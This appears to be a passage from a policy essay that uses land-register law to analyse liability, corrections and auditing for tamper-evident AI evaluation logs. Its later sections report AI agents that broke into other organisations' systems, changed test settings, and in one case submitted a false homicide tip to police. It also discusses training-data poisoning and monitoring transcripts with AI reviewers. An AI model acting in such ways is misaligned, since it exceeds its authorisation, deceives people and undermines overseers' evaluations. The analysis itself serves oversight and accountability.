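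A false entry should stay in the log, but nobody should have to treat it as true. In most cases an AI log entry is only evidence of what the developer claimed, and a court can compare it with the test files, a repeat of the test and staff testimony.

### Correcting a log that nobody can edit

When an English registrar corrects a mistake, the next buyer sees the corrected entry. An append-only log, in which the operator may add entries but not change them, has to keep the old one. The developer corrects its score by adding a new entry that supersedes the old. For the visit-note model, the new entry might contain:

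1. The hash and position of the old entry.
2. The false value, the correct one and the hash of the weights they describe.
3. The reason for the change, and the date when the developer discovered the problem.
4. A signature from the developer, so that a rival cannot withdraw the score in its name.

The third item should also state whether the old entry was wrong from the start. English courts do not treat a register entry as a mistake because of later events if it was correct when the registrar made it. The same distinction is useful in a log. Suppose the May entry records a score of 96. If the model did score 96 in May and then scored 93 on a new test in October, the May entry was accurate and the October entry is an update. If the model actually scored 91 in May, the May entry was false, and everyone who relied on it needs to reconsider.

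A correction is only another claim by the log's writer. A developer could log an accurate test score of 91 and later "correct" it to 96, so readers should ask for the test files behind any correction.

The old entry also still passes every check. Its inclusion proof shows that the log contains a score of 96, which remains true after the correction. If the hospital's software checks only that proof, it will keep reporting no problem. The hospital needs to know whether anyone has added a later entry about the same model, and an inclusion proof cannot show that nobody has.

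The hospital, or a monitor it trusts, could solve this by reading every new entry. Alternatively, the operator could keep a second Merkle tree as an index, with one fixed place for each model's latest status. A short proof would show the hospital what is recorded there. The operator would publish the index's root along with the log's, and monitors would check that the index agrees with the log, because the operator could otherwise leave the correction out of the index.

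Later entries in a log can rely on a false one, as they can in a land register. The software company may have logged a statement that its service uses a model with a score of 96, and the hospital may have logged an approval that cites this statement. Correcting the original entry for the score does not change either of these. If each entry includes the hash of the one it relies on, a program can follow the links and flag every entry that depends on the false score. It cannot find copies of the score outside the log, such as in a sales brochure or the minutes of a hospital committee.

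People therefore have to pass on news of a correction outside the log. The developer may not know who has read a public log, but it knows it supplied the software company, which knows it supplied the hospital. Contracts could require each of them to notify its own customers. The hospital can also check the log itself, but if it checks rarely, it may learn of a correction late. Suppose the developer logs the correction on 10 October. At 10,000 notes a month, a hospital that checks on the first of each month learns about it after 22 days, in which the model has missed about 370 more follow-up steps than the hospital expected. With daily checks, the figure would be about 17.

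A buyer may be protected despite having received a vague warning. In the Stanbarr case, the buyer of a Toronto property received an email before the sale closed, in which a lawyer for other lenders wrote that his clients had never received notice of the sale and that any sale would be invalid. The notices had never gone out, probably because someone had posted the wrong documents by accident. The buyer went ahead after the seller's lawyer swore that he had sent them, and the Court of Appeal let the buyer keep the property. As Hourigan explains, Ontario courts ask what a buyer actually knew, not what it would have found out by making inquiries. The legal defect was that nobody had sent the notices properly, but the lenders' lawyer had complained only that they had not arrived.

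A court might well judge a hospital more strictly than a land buyer, especially if patients were at risk. Even so, the hospital could carry on as before if the developer's message said that it was "reviewing its evaluation results". The message should state that the model scored 91, not 96, identify the affected versions and explain which follow-up steps the model tends to miss. The hospital could then stop using the model or have doctors check every draft. In either case, it could review the notes the model has already produced to find patients who need a call.

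## Who should pay when a logged claim is false?

After the hospital learns from a correction that the visit-note model scored 91, not 96, someone still has to pay for the consequences. Suppose the hospital spends $400,000 reviewing old notes and $600,000 treating and compensating patients who missed a follow-up. It could bear the $1 million itself or try to recover it from the developer, an outside evaluator that confirmed the score, or the log operator. Land title systems handle similar losses through a state fund, private insurance, or claims against the professionals who vouched for the parties.

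### A state fund

In England and Wales, someone who suffers a loss because of a mistake in the land register can claim compensation directly from HM Land Registry, without first suing the fraudster or a careless lawyer. The Law Commission calls the registry an "insurer of first resort". After paying, the registry can use its right of recourse to try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

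HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives these payments for the year to March 2026:

| Kind of claim | Claims | Paid, including costs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forgery | 5 | £932,886 | 38% |
| Errors in register entries, or omissions from them | 80 | £909,628 | 37% |
| Mistakes about the extent of a property | 77 | £361,395 | 15% |
| Everything else | 613 | £237,800 | 10% |
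| Total | 775 | £2,441,709 | 100% |

The fraud claims cost about £187,000 each on average, and the others about £2,000. The total came to about 53 pence for each of the year's 4.6 million applications to change the register.

That is very cheap, but payouts in 2025-26 may have been unusually low. The registry received nine new fraud claims worth £6.0 million that year, more than twice what it paid on all claims. In 2016-17 it paid about £7.0 million, 71% of it on 53 fraud claims.

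The registry recovered £112,192 through recourse in 2025-26, less than 5% of what it paid out. The year before, it recovered £399,185, or about 25%. It can never recover some payments, because it made the mistakes itself.

### Private title insurance

Most American states keep registers of deeds, which don't guarantee ownership, so buyers and lenders usually take out title insurance. The buyer pays a single premium at purchase. The insurer searches the records, excludes any defects it finds, and covers hidden ones, such as a forged deed from 20 years earlier, up to the policy limit. It also pays for lawyers if someone challenges the buyer's ownership. A standard policy doesn't cover forgery after the purchase, though some more expensive ones do.

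In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reported that title insurers spent around 5% of premiums on claims, compared with over 70% for property and casualty insurers. Insurers argue this shows how well their searches work. Critics think customers pay too much, and point out that much of the premium goes to the agents who sell the policies.

A hospital could in principle insure itself against a false score. The insurer would be risking its own money, so it would have reason to ask for the test files before quoting a price. But it would have few past claims on which to base a premium, and it might exclude whatever it could not check, which could be most of the risk if the developer kept its weights and test questions secret.

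### Liability of the professionals: Dreamvar

Dreamvar, a small company, agreed to buy a London property from a man posing as its owner. The law firm Mishcon de Reya acted for Dreamvar, and Mary Monson Solicitors acted for the impostor. According to Kingsley Napley (2018), Mishcon sent the other firm £1.1 million to complete the purchase. The registry spotted the fraud before it registered the sale, but by then the money had disappeared.

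The registry owed nothing because it had refused the fraudulent transfer, and the state guarantee starts only once a transfer is registered. If the registry had missed the fraud and registered the transfer, it would have had to compensate whoever ended up without the property. Dreamvar sued both law firms instead.

Mishcon held Dreamvar's money on trust and paid it out for a purchase that was not genuine. The trial judge found that Mishcon had behaved reasonably but made it pay anyway. Radcliffe Chambers' *Dreamvar* (2018) notes that the judge also left Mishcon without a remedy against Mary Monson, the firm that had failed to check the impostor's identity properly.

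In May 2018 the Court of Appeal decided the case together with a similar one, P&P Property v Owen White & Catlin. It held the sellers' solicitors liable for breach of trust too, so Mishcon could seek a contribution from Mary Monson. Gatehouse Chambers' *Dreamvar* (2018) explains that a seller's solicitor holds the buyer's money on trust until completion, and that handing it over for forged documents does not count as completion.

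A court can excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably and ought fairly to be excused. The majority refused to excuse Mishcon, mainly because it was insured and Dreamvar was not. Lady Justice Gloster, dissenting, did not think the court should favour one commercial party over another "simply because one, and not the other, has insurance". Deka Chambers' *Court of Appeal decision on Imposter Fraud* (2018) called the judgment bad news for solicitors who handle property sales and for their insurers.

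Two of P&P's claims failed for reasons that could also defeat a claim by someone who relied on a log. The negligence claim failed because the seller's solicitors had not assumed any responsibility towards P&P, the buyer, which was not their client. P&P also argued that the solicitors had implicitly promised that they were acting for the real owner. That claim failed because P&P's director had assumed that the solicitors had done their checks, and had not relied on the promise.

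If a hospital sued an evaluator over a false score in the log, the evaluator might owe no duty to a stranger who read its entry. The hospital might also be unable to show that it had relied on that entry rather than on a general impression that somebody had tested the model. It could avoid this second problem by citing the entry's hash in its purchase contract.

### The Law Commission's identity duty

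In its 2018 report, the Law Commission found that the registry bore the risk of fraud but was not best placed to detect it. The registry sees documents, while conveyancers deal with the people who sign them. A conveyancer who skimped on an identity check usually lost nothing when a false transfer got through, because the registry paid and passed the cost on to all its customers through fees. People take less care when somebody else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard.

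Recourse did little to change this. In each of the ten years before the Law Commission's 2016 consultation, the registry recovered between 1% and 20% of its indemnity payments. The Law Commission's impact assessment gives more recent annual averages of about £220,000 recovered and £7.8 million paid. Part of the difficulty was that after compensating the original owner, the registry could generally recover the money from the buyer's conveyancer only by showing that the conveyancer owed a duty to the owner, who was not the conveyancer's client.

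The Law Commission proposed a narrow duty on conveyancers to take reasonable care to verify their own clients' identities. After consulting conveyancers, the registry would set the steps they must follow. The registry would still compensate the victim first, and could then recover the money from a conveyancer who had skipped the steps. A conveyancer who had followed them would owe nothing, even if the client turned out to be an impostor.

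A 2012 Act in Scotland imposes a broader duty to take reasonable care not to make the land register inaccurate. It also denies compensation when the claimant's own conveyancer caused the inaccuracy. The Law Commission rejected both rules for England and Wales. It thought that denying compensation would make innocent people lose money through carelessness they could neither see nor control, and that under a general duty conveyancers would not know how much checking was enough.

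The impact assessment estimated losses from registered title fraud at about £10.97 million a year. It assumed that identity fraud caused 60% of these losses and that the new duty would prevent 60% of the losses from identity fraud, saving £3.95 million a year. Both percentages are little more than informed guesses. The assessment also forecast a negligible effect on conveyancers' insurance premiums, partly because Dreamvar had already increased their liability.

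The government accepted the proposal in March 2021 and, as Griffin reports, wanted to extend it to people who act without a conveyancer. The proposal does not appear to have become law. The Law Commission (2026) names two of its bills that Parliament enacted in the year to March 2026, one on arbitration and one on digital property.

The registry has meanwhile introduced a reward for conveyancers who meet its standard for identity checks, but it doesn't require them to meet it. Under the standard, set out in HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 81*, the conveyancer uses software to read the chip in the client's passport and compare the photo with a live image of the client's face. A seller's conveyancer must also find two documents that connect the client to the property. If conveyancers do all this, the registry promises not to seek recourse against them over identity checks, unless they ignored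 a reasonable doubt.

Fraud payments have fallen from £4.9 million in 2016-17 to £0.9 million in 2025-26. The optional standard, launched in 2021, might have helped, but so might Dreamvar and the registry's own checks. A few large claims could reverse the fall.

### Who can avoid a false entry most cheaply?

The Law Commission's reasoning follows a principle that the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party will then take a precaution whenever it costs less than the loss it prevents.

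Suppose there is a 5% chance that the visit-note score is wrong, and a wrong score would cost the hospital $1 million, so the expected loss is $50,000. The developer could pay a second engineer $2,000 to recheck the scoring, which would cut the chance of an error to 1% and the expected loss to $10,000. To get the same reduction, the hospital would have to spend $60,000 building its own test.

If the hospital bears the loss, it won't spend $60,000 to save $40,000, and the developer has no direct reason to spend anything. If the developer bears the loss, it spends the $2,000 on the recheck. The hospital could also pay the developer to do this, but it would first have to know that the scoring needed rechecking.

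The cheapest avoider depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who could probably have avoided it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 91 and the developer logged 96 | Developer | Compare the entry with the test results before signing |
| An outside evaluator tested the wrong version | Evaluator | Hash the weights it is about to test |
| The hospital and a regulator saw different logs | Log operator | Keep a single log and have witnesses sign it |
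| The hospital used the model on children's notes, but the test covered only adults | Hospital | Read the description of the test |
| The hospital missed a correction | Hospital, if the developer published it properly | Check the log for updates |

Patients don't appear in the table because they could not have avoided any of these errors. A rule that left them with the loss would be hard to justify on any grounds, including Calabresi's.

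### Making the developer pay

The developer is the obvious party to charge for an ordinary false score, because it has the test files, controls the signing key and earns money from the model. It is also the only party certain to know how many times it ran the test.

The developer may not have enough money to pay, though. If 50 hospitals each lose $1 million and the developer has assets of $2 million, the hospitals recover at most 4% of their losses. The developer also has less incentive to take care, because it can't lose more than it has. A precaution that reduced the chance of this disaster by two percentage points would be worth $1 million to the hospitals but only about $40,000 to the developer, so the developer would refuse to spend $100,000 on it.

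Compulsory insurance would help with both problems. The hospitals would have someone to collect from, and the insurer might charge less to developers that had their scores rechecked. But insurance brings back moral hazard, so the developer should still have to pay the first part of any loss.

### Making the evaluator pay

An independent evaluator is in much the same position as a conveyancer. Customers trust a score more because the evaluator vouches for it, and the evaluator can see things they cannot. If the evaluator pays nothing for its mistakes, it may be tempted to please the developer that hires it.

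This liability could leave nobody willing to do the work. Suppose an evaluator charges $50,000, the same 50 hospitals rely on its entry, and it has a 1% chance of making a careless mistake. Its expected liability is $500,000, ten times its fee. It could refuse the job, raise its price more than tenfold, or write a report too vague for anyone to prove wrong.

In the American case Ultramares v Touche (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make merely careless auditors liable to every lender who might read a balance sheet. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", and a public log has an even larger class of potential readers.

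The Law Commission's narrow duty could limit evaluators' liability. An evaluator could be liable for skipping specified steps, such as hashing the weights, keeping the model's answers and reporting every run, but not for failing to foresee how the model would behave in a new hospital. A cap on damages would make the remaining risk easier to insure. Evaluators might do only the listed steps, so they should lose this protection if they ignore an obvious warning sign, as conveyancers do under the registry's standard.

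### Making the log operator pay

Hospitals would find it simplest to claim from the operator, because they would have one known party to approach. The operator could spread the cost over everyone who writes to the log through fees, as the English registry does.

But the registry examines the transfers it guarantees. A log operator that guaranteed scores it had not checked would attract the developers with the least reliable scores. Those developers would also have less reason to be careful.

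The losses would also be harder to spread. A forged transfer usually affects one property, but a false score can affect every customer of the model at once. If 200 developers each paid $5,000 a year into a fund, it would collect $1 million a year, and the 50 hospitals' losses would use up 50 years of contributions.

Charging the operator for its own failures makes more sense. It should pay if it shows different histories to different readers, loses an entry after giving a receipt for it, or admits a writer that its published rules exclude. It can prevent all these failures without knowing anything about medicine.

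### Leaving the loss with the hospital

The hospital decides how to use the model and can check the model's drafts against the patients' charts. If the hospital knew somebody else would always pay, its doctors might check less carefully.

But the hospital couldn't see the four bad runs the developer left out. If the law required every hospital to repeat the evaluation, 50 hospitals could each spend $60,000, or $3 million in total, to find a mistake the developer could have found for $2,000.

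English land law already reduces the indemnity if the claimant's own lack of care contributed to the loss. A court could similarly give the hospital full compensation for harm in the first months, and less for later harm that a routine check of its drafts would have prevented.

The best arrangement probably copies the order of payment in the English system. Injured patients would claim compensation from the hospital, so they wouldn't have to work out which company was at fault. The hospital would then recover the money from the developer or its insurer, and from any evaluator or operator that had broken a specific duty. The registry's poor record of recovering money shows that a right of recourse isn't enough without a clear duty and a party able to pay. A signed log makes it easier to identify who made a claim, but it doesn't clarify their duty or make them able to pay.

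### Would developers simply record less?

Liability gives developers a reason to keep worse records. Suppose the developer is deciding whether to log a bad test score of 88. If patients are later harmed and the developer loses in court, it will owe $500,000 in compensation and $500,000 in penalties. It thinks its chance of losing is 30% if the score is in the log and 10% if nobody knows about it. Logging the score would raise its expected cost from $100,000 to $300,000.

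A court could respond by treating a missing record as proof against the developer. This works only if somebody finds out that the record is missing. With a 10% chance of that, the expected cost of leaving the score out is:

```
run discovered:       10% x $1,000,000        = $100,000
run not discovered:   90% x 10% x $1,000,000  =  $90,000
total                                         = $190,000
```

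Staying silent is still cheaper for the developer. Now suppose the law also waives the penalties, but not the compensation, for anything the developer logged promptly and honestly. The expected cost of logging the bad score falls to 30% of $500,000, or $150,000, which makes logging it cheaper than staying silent. The figures are invented, but they suggest that protecting honest logging and threatening penalties may work together where neither would be enough alone.

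Under a similar rule in aviation, an American pilot who unintentionally breaks a regulation and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. American law also keeps certain hospital safety reports confidential, but courts can still obtain the patient's ordinary medical records.

A protection for AI logs would have to deal with cases like these:

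| What the developer logs | Should it escape penalties? |
|---|---|
| A scoring bug, a week after finding it | Yes |
| All five test runs, including the 88 | Yes, if it reports them accurately |
| A correction, the day after the hospital's lawyers ask for the test files | No, because the error was about to come out anyway |
| A correction to a score that it knew was false in May | No |

The hospital should still be able to use all four entries as evidence. If candid entries were completely inadmissible, a developer could keep its worst results out of court by logging them. The developer should also have to tell its customers about a serious problem. Otherwise, it could earn the protection by burying one honest sentence among thousands of routine entries.

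The difference between the second and fourth cases depends on what the developer knew, which is often hard to prove. A strict deadline would reduce disputes, but it would also punish some honest developers who were slow to understand their results.

### False AI records under present law

Few laws deal specifically with false statements about AI safety, and those that do would probably not cover the visit-note score. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

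SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If a large developer breaks the rule, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which goes to the state rather than to a hospital that relied on the statement.

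New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the California law. The state's attorney general can then sue large developers for false statements or missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Ordinary consumer law covers more cases, because it can apply to a false claim about almost any product. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures. In 2025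 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed two larger companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible consumer protection violations, and was seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC's power to act against deceptive practices could cover a false safety claim, but a subpoena is only a demand for evidence.

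California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, has less to do with false records. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Logs could help a court establish what the agents did and when staff knew, but the core of the allegation does not depend on any record being false.

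In the European Union, an injured patient may not need to prove that anyone lied. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from defects, even without negligence. A claim against the visit-note developer could go as follows:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible.
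2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and protects its trade secrets.
3. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective.
4. If the developer complies but the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is so complex, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
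5. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

A tamper-evident log would make the disclosure more useful. If the developer had logged a commitment to its test files in May, the court could check that the developer handed over those same files and not a set cleaned up in October.

But the disclosure rule covers only evidence that the developer has. A developer that never recorded its bad runs has nothing to hand over, so the presumption in step 3 may not apply, which gives developers another reason to record less. The Directive partly closes this gap by also requiring courts to presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Its preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. This second presumption will matter more once the AI Act's logging duties apply.

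Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, injury and damage to private property. The patient could seek compensation for a missed diagnosis, but the hospital could not recover the $400,000 it spent reviewing notes. An evaluator that only tested the model would usually not be liable under the Directive, because it did not make the product. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims against evaluators and hospitals depend mostly on national law.

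The hospital will usually have to rely on its contract or the general law of misrepresentation to recover its own losses. Its position would be much stronger if the developer had promised in the contract that the logged score was accurate and that the log contained every run, and had agreed to carry enough insurance to pay if either promise was false.

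## Where should limited checking effort go?

A developer who must pay for false entries has a reason to check the log, but a heavily used AI system can produce millions of entries, which is too many to check closely. Part of the decision is when to check. A checker can examine a claim before it enters the log, examine a random sample of entries later, or notify the people an entry affects and let them object.

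| Method | When it works | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before entry | Before anyone relies on the entry | Impostors, missing documents, details that don't match | Falsehoods that don't show in the documents |
| Random check afterwards | Weeks or months later | Widespread errors | A few false entries among thousands |
| Notice to those affected | As soon as the claim arrives | Claims that a particular person knows to be false | Claims that affect nobody in particular, or whose recipient ignores the notice |

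Checking entries before adding them to the log protects everyone who later reads them, but it delays everyone who submits an honest entry. Random checks of entries already in the log avoid that delay, but a hospital may have relied on a false entry for months before anyone checks it. A small sample will also probably miss a single false entry, just as it would miss a single false training segment.

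Random checks are the best way to measure how common errors are. If a checker picks 300 entries at random and all are true, the error rate is probably below 1%, since a log with a 1% error rate would pass this check only about 5% of the time.

Notices are cheap because the recipient often knows the answer already. A homeowner doesn't need to investigate whether she is selling her house.

### What England's land registry catches

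HM Land Registry, which covers England and Wales, checks applications before making entries and also uses notices. Its counter-fraud team trains caseworkers to flag applications that don't seem right (HM Land Registry, 2025). In 2024-25, it received 4,429,092 applications to create or update entries and identified 86 as fraudulent, or about one in 51,500. In 2025-26, it prevented 63 fraudulent registrations.

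HM Land Registry's free Property Alert service emails subscribers as soon as it receives an application to change the record of a property they are watching. In one case, someone applied to transfer a bungalow for £360,000, well below the average price in the area. The owners got an alert, visited, and found new locks and a For Sale sign. They contacted the registry, which cancelled the application.

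By March 2026 the service had more than 900,000 active accounts, 14.6% more than a year earlier, though this figure doesn't measure how many alerts were sent or frauds stopped. The register has more than 27 million titles, so most of them probably aren't monitored. Landlords and owners of second homes are especially vulnerable, because they don't live in the property and may not notice a For Sale sign.

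Tips from the public help too. Someone called the registry's fraud line about suspicious activity at several addresses, and investigators found 29 applications affected by a group of people and companies that appeared to be linked. The registry cancelled the fraudulent applications, and the main offender went to prison for ten years. A random check might have found one of the 29 without revealing the others.

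Since August 2025 the registry has also accepted qualified electronic signatures, which require an identity check before the person signs. The check can include facial recognition. Nobody can alter the signed record undetected, and the deed no longer needs a witness. This system would have made it much harder for Mrs Frazer to forge her husband's signature. It might not have stopped the Penelope Hastings impostor, whose face would have matched the passport. It would not have helped the Breskvars, who really did sign the blank transfer.

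An AI log could require the same identity check for anyone who signs on a developer's behalf, though a real employee could still sign a false score.

The registry's counts include only the fraud it detected, so it would report none if it stopped checking. An undetected forgery is counted as an honest application, which means the true number for 2024-25 was at least 86 and could be much higher. Fraud can also take years to come to light. The following year's count of 63 doesn't show that fraud fell, partly because the registry may have missed more of it and partly because identified applications and prevented registrations may not be the same measure.

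Auditors of an AI log could estimate how many false entries their checkers miss by planting known false entries in a test copy. If the checkers found 12 of the 20 planted entries (60%) and 30 false entries that were already in the log, the original log would probably contain about 50 false entries. This assumes that the original false entries are as easy to find as the planted ones, which is doubtful if somebody is hiding them.

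Some frauds don't involve the register, so even a perfect one wouldn't prevent them. Between April 2024 and March 2025, victims reported 143 cases in which criminals tricked them into sending house deposits or purchase money to the wrong account, with losses of £11.7 million. Similarly, a developer could log the true score of 91 and print 96 in its sales brochure.

### When is a check worth its cost?

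A check is worth making when:

```
cost of the check < chance that the entry is false
                    x chance that the check finds this in time
                    x loss avoided
```

Suppose 50 hospitals use the visit-note model, and each would lose $1 million if the model performed worse than the logged score. The figures below are invented for illustration:

| Entry | Check | Chance it is false | Chance of finding this in time | Loss avoided | Expected benefit | Cost |
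|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each hospital hashes the file it runs and compares it with the hash of the tested weights | 2% | 95% | $50 million | $950,000 | $5,000 |
| Evaluation | An outside evaluator repeats the test on new cases | 5% | 80% | $50 million | $2 million | $60,000 |
| Dataset | An auditor traces the riskiest records to their source | 10% | 50% | $2 million | $100,000 | $20,000 |
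| One routine entry | A person compares it with the file behind it | 1% | 90% | $200 | $1.80 | $10 |

Here, a false weights entry lists the tested weights as the version in service when the hospitals are running something else. The loss from a false dataset entry is smaller because it includes only claims from patients who had refused consent and the cost of retraining without their records.

The checks on the weights, evaluation and dataset are all worth making, but having someone read every routine entry is not. Whether a check is worth making can also depend on how many parties share its cost. In the earlier example, a single hospital would not spend $60,000 on a test that saves it $40,000, but two hospitals splitting the cost would each save more than they spent.

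Delay reduces the benefit. If the harm builds up evenly over a year and the evaluator reports after six months, the hospitals can avoid only half of it, and the expected benefit falls to $1 million. The cost should also include the expense of false alarms, such as the staff time a hospital spends investigating a mismatch caused by a harmless software update.

### Rare, costly errors and common, cheap ones

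The English registry deals with both kinds. It sends applicants around 800,000 requests a year to fix mistakes or supply missing information. These cost the property industry an estimated £17 million, or about £21 per request. The average fraud payment in 2025-26 was about £187,000, equal to the cost of about 8,800 requests. If an experienced caseworker could spend a week either stopping one more fraud or preventing 1,000 routine mistakes, stopping the fraud would save far more.

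In total, though, the routine mistakes cost the industry much more than the registry paid out for fraud. Even so, the caseworker should spend the week where the work would prevent the most additional loss, which may not be where total losses are largest. Mistakes that each cost little are better handled by methods that take little work per case. The registry added more automatic checks that run before a firm submits an application, offered free training, and published each firm's rate of avoidable mistakes. It sent about 108,000 fewer requests last year, and a third of its professional customers reduced their rates. An AI log could similarly reject any evaluation entry that lacks a hash of the weights or the number of test runs, with almost no work per entry.

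Expensive checks for rare errors are justified mainly when the checker has some way to narrow the search. If one application in 51,500 is fraudulent and each fraud costs £187,000, even a perfect check is worth only about £3.60 per application. Suppose a quick screen picks out 1% of applications, and these include half of the frauds. About one in 1,030 of the selected applications is then fraudulent, so a thorough check of each is worth up to about £180. The checker would still investigate more than a thousand honest applicants for each fraudster. The £3.60 figure is probably too low because it leaves out undetected fraud.

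### An order of priority

If money is short, the checks with the most benefit per dollar should come first. In the illustrative table, each dollar brings $190 for the weights, $33 for the evaluation, $5 for the dataset and 18 cents for a routine entry. That suggests this order:

1. Confirm that the model in service has the weights that were tested.
2. Have someone independent run the evaluations on which the most depends.
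3. Trace the riskiest training data to its source.
4. Sample the routine entries.

Another reason to start with the weights is that even an excellent evaluation is of little use to a hospital running a different model, just as LMArena's Llama 4 ranking was of little use to people who downloaded the released version.

Independent evaluation comes next because a false score can affect every customer, and the developer both runs the test and profits from the result. Running the test on somebody else's computers would also make it harder for the developer's AI agents to change the test's settings, as OpenAI's did in July.

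Which part of the training data an auditor checks matters a great deal. Banerjee and Aarne warn that as datasets grow, sampling and manual inspection become less likely to find a small number of poisoned documents. Suppose someone has planted 250 of them in a dataset of 10 million documents. An auditor who reads 1,000 documents at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one. If the auditor knows that all 250 must be among 100,000 documents that anyone on the internet could edit, and reads 1,000 of those at random, the chance is about 92%. The auditor still has to recognise a poisoned document on reading it, and a careful attacker will try to make it look ordinary.

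A sample of routine entries can reveal a problem that affects many others. This can make sampling worthwhile even though it seems to fail the decision rule, since reading one entry costs $10 and saves $1.80. Suppose a log gains 100,000 routine entries a year, and 1% of them are false. If each false entry costs $200, the total is $200,000 a year. Reading 300 entries costs $3,000 and should turn up about three false ones. If these all come from the same bug, and that bug causes half of the errors, fixing it saves $100,000 a year.

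The hash comparison's lead is fairly robust. It stays ahead of the evaluation unless the chance of a mismatch is below about 0.35%. But it loses its lead if the model runs on the developer's servers and the hospitals can't hash the file. If each hospital then had to spend $5,000 on attestation or another substitute, the benefit would fall to $3.80 per dollar, below that of the dataset check.

The evaluation and the dataset can easily change places on the list. Tracing the data would come first if the model only drafted appointment reminders and a wrong score would cost each hospital less than $150,000. It would also move up if the data could cause a much larger loss, as with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books or a backdoor that reached all 50 hospitals. A developer should therefore redo the calculation for its own case instead of copying the list.

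Software may reduce the need for sampling, because it can read everything. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests had found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that this scan flagged.

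The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test. A search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time. Claude did the reviewing, so if it shares a weakness with the models under review, it could miss the same problems they did.

### Who should check, and who should pay?

The hospital is well placed to check the weights if it has the file, because the check takes no special knowledge and the hospital has no reason to fake the result. Checking the evaluation requires someone with medical and technical skills who doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. An auditor who traces patient records must also be able to keep them confidential.

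An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, since a developer that receives a 91 can hire someone else next year. The hospitals could instead pay $1,200 each to cover the $60,000 evaluation. Each would get an expected benefit of $40,000, but would do even better by letting the other 49 pay. Adding the fee to the price of the model avoids this problem. The developer would collect the money, and a hospital association or regulator would choose the evaluator and pay it the same amount whatever the score. A second evaluator could occasionally repeat the work, so that the first expects that its work may be checked.

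Outside checkers can help even before they find anything. Anthropic noticed the transcripts missing from its first scan while gathering material for METR. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which studies AI oversight, welcomed the company's later disclosures but argued that they showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

### Who could get the alert?

Some AI log entries affect people who could respond to a notice much as the owners of the bungalow did:

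| Entry | Who could get a notice | What they would recognise |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset and its licence | The dataset's creators | A licence they never granted |
| A set of patient records | The hospital that supplied them | Patients who had refused consent |
| An outside evaluator's score | The evaluator | A score it never gave, or the wrong model version |
| A change to the model in service | Hospitals that use the model | A change they had not approved |
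| The developer's own test score | The engineers who ran the test | A score different from the one they saw |

The last row is the hardest to fill. The patients who would suffer from a false score can't recognise it, and no outsider knows what happened in the developer's test, but the engineers do. If they saw a score of 91 and a manager logged 96, an automatic notice of the log entry would let them see the discrepancy. They would also need legal protection and someone outside the company to report it to.

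Property Alert works partly because the notice arrives while the registry can still refuse the application. A log operator could copy this by marking an entry as pending for a week so that recipients have time to object. The operator would also have to send few enough notices for people to read them. Cloudflare missed the false Fina certificates partly because it had more alerts than its staff could review.

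### The Philadelphia tip: two records that nobody read

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and invited tips about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form as though it were a witness and submitted it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes details from Anthropic's account. In the tip, the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the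 page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

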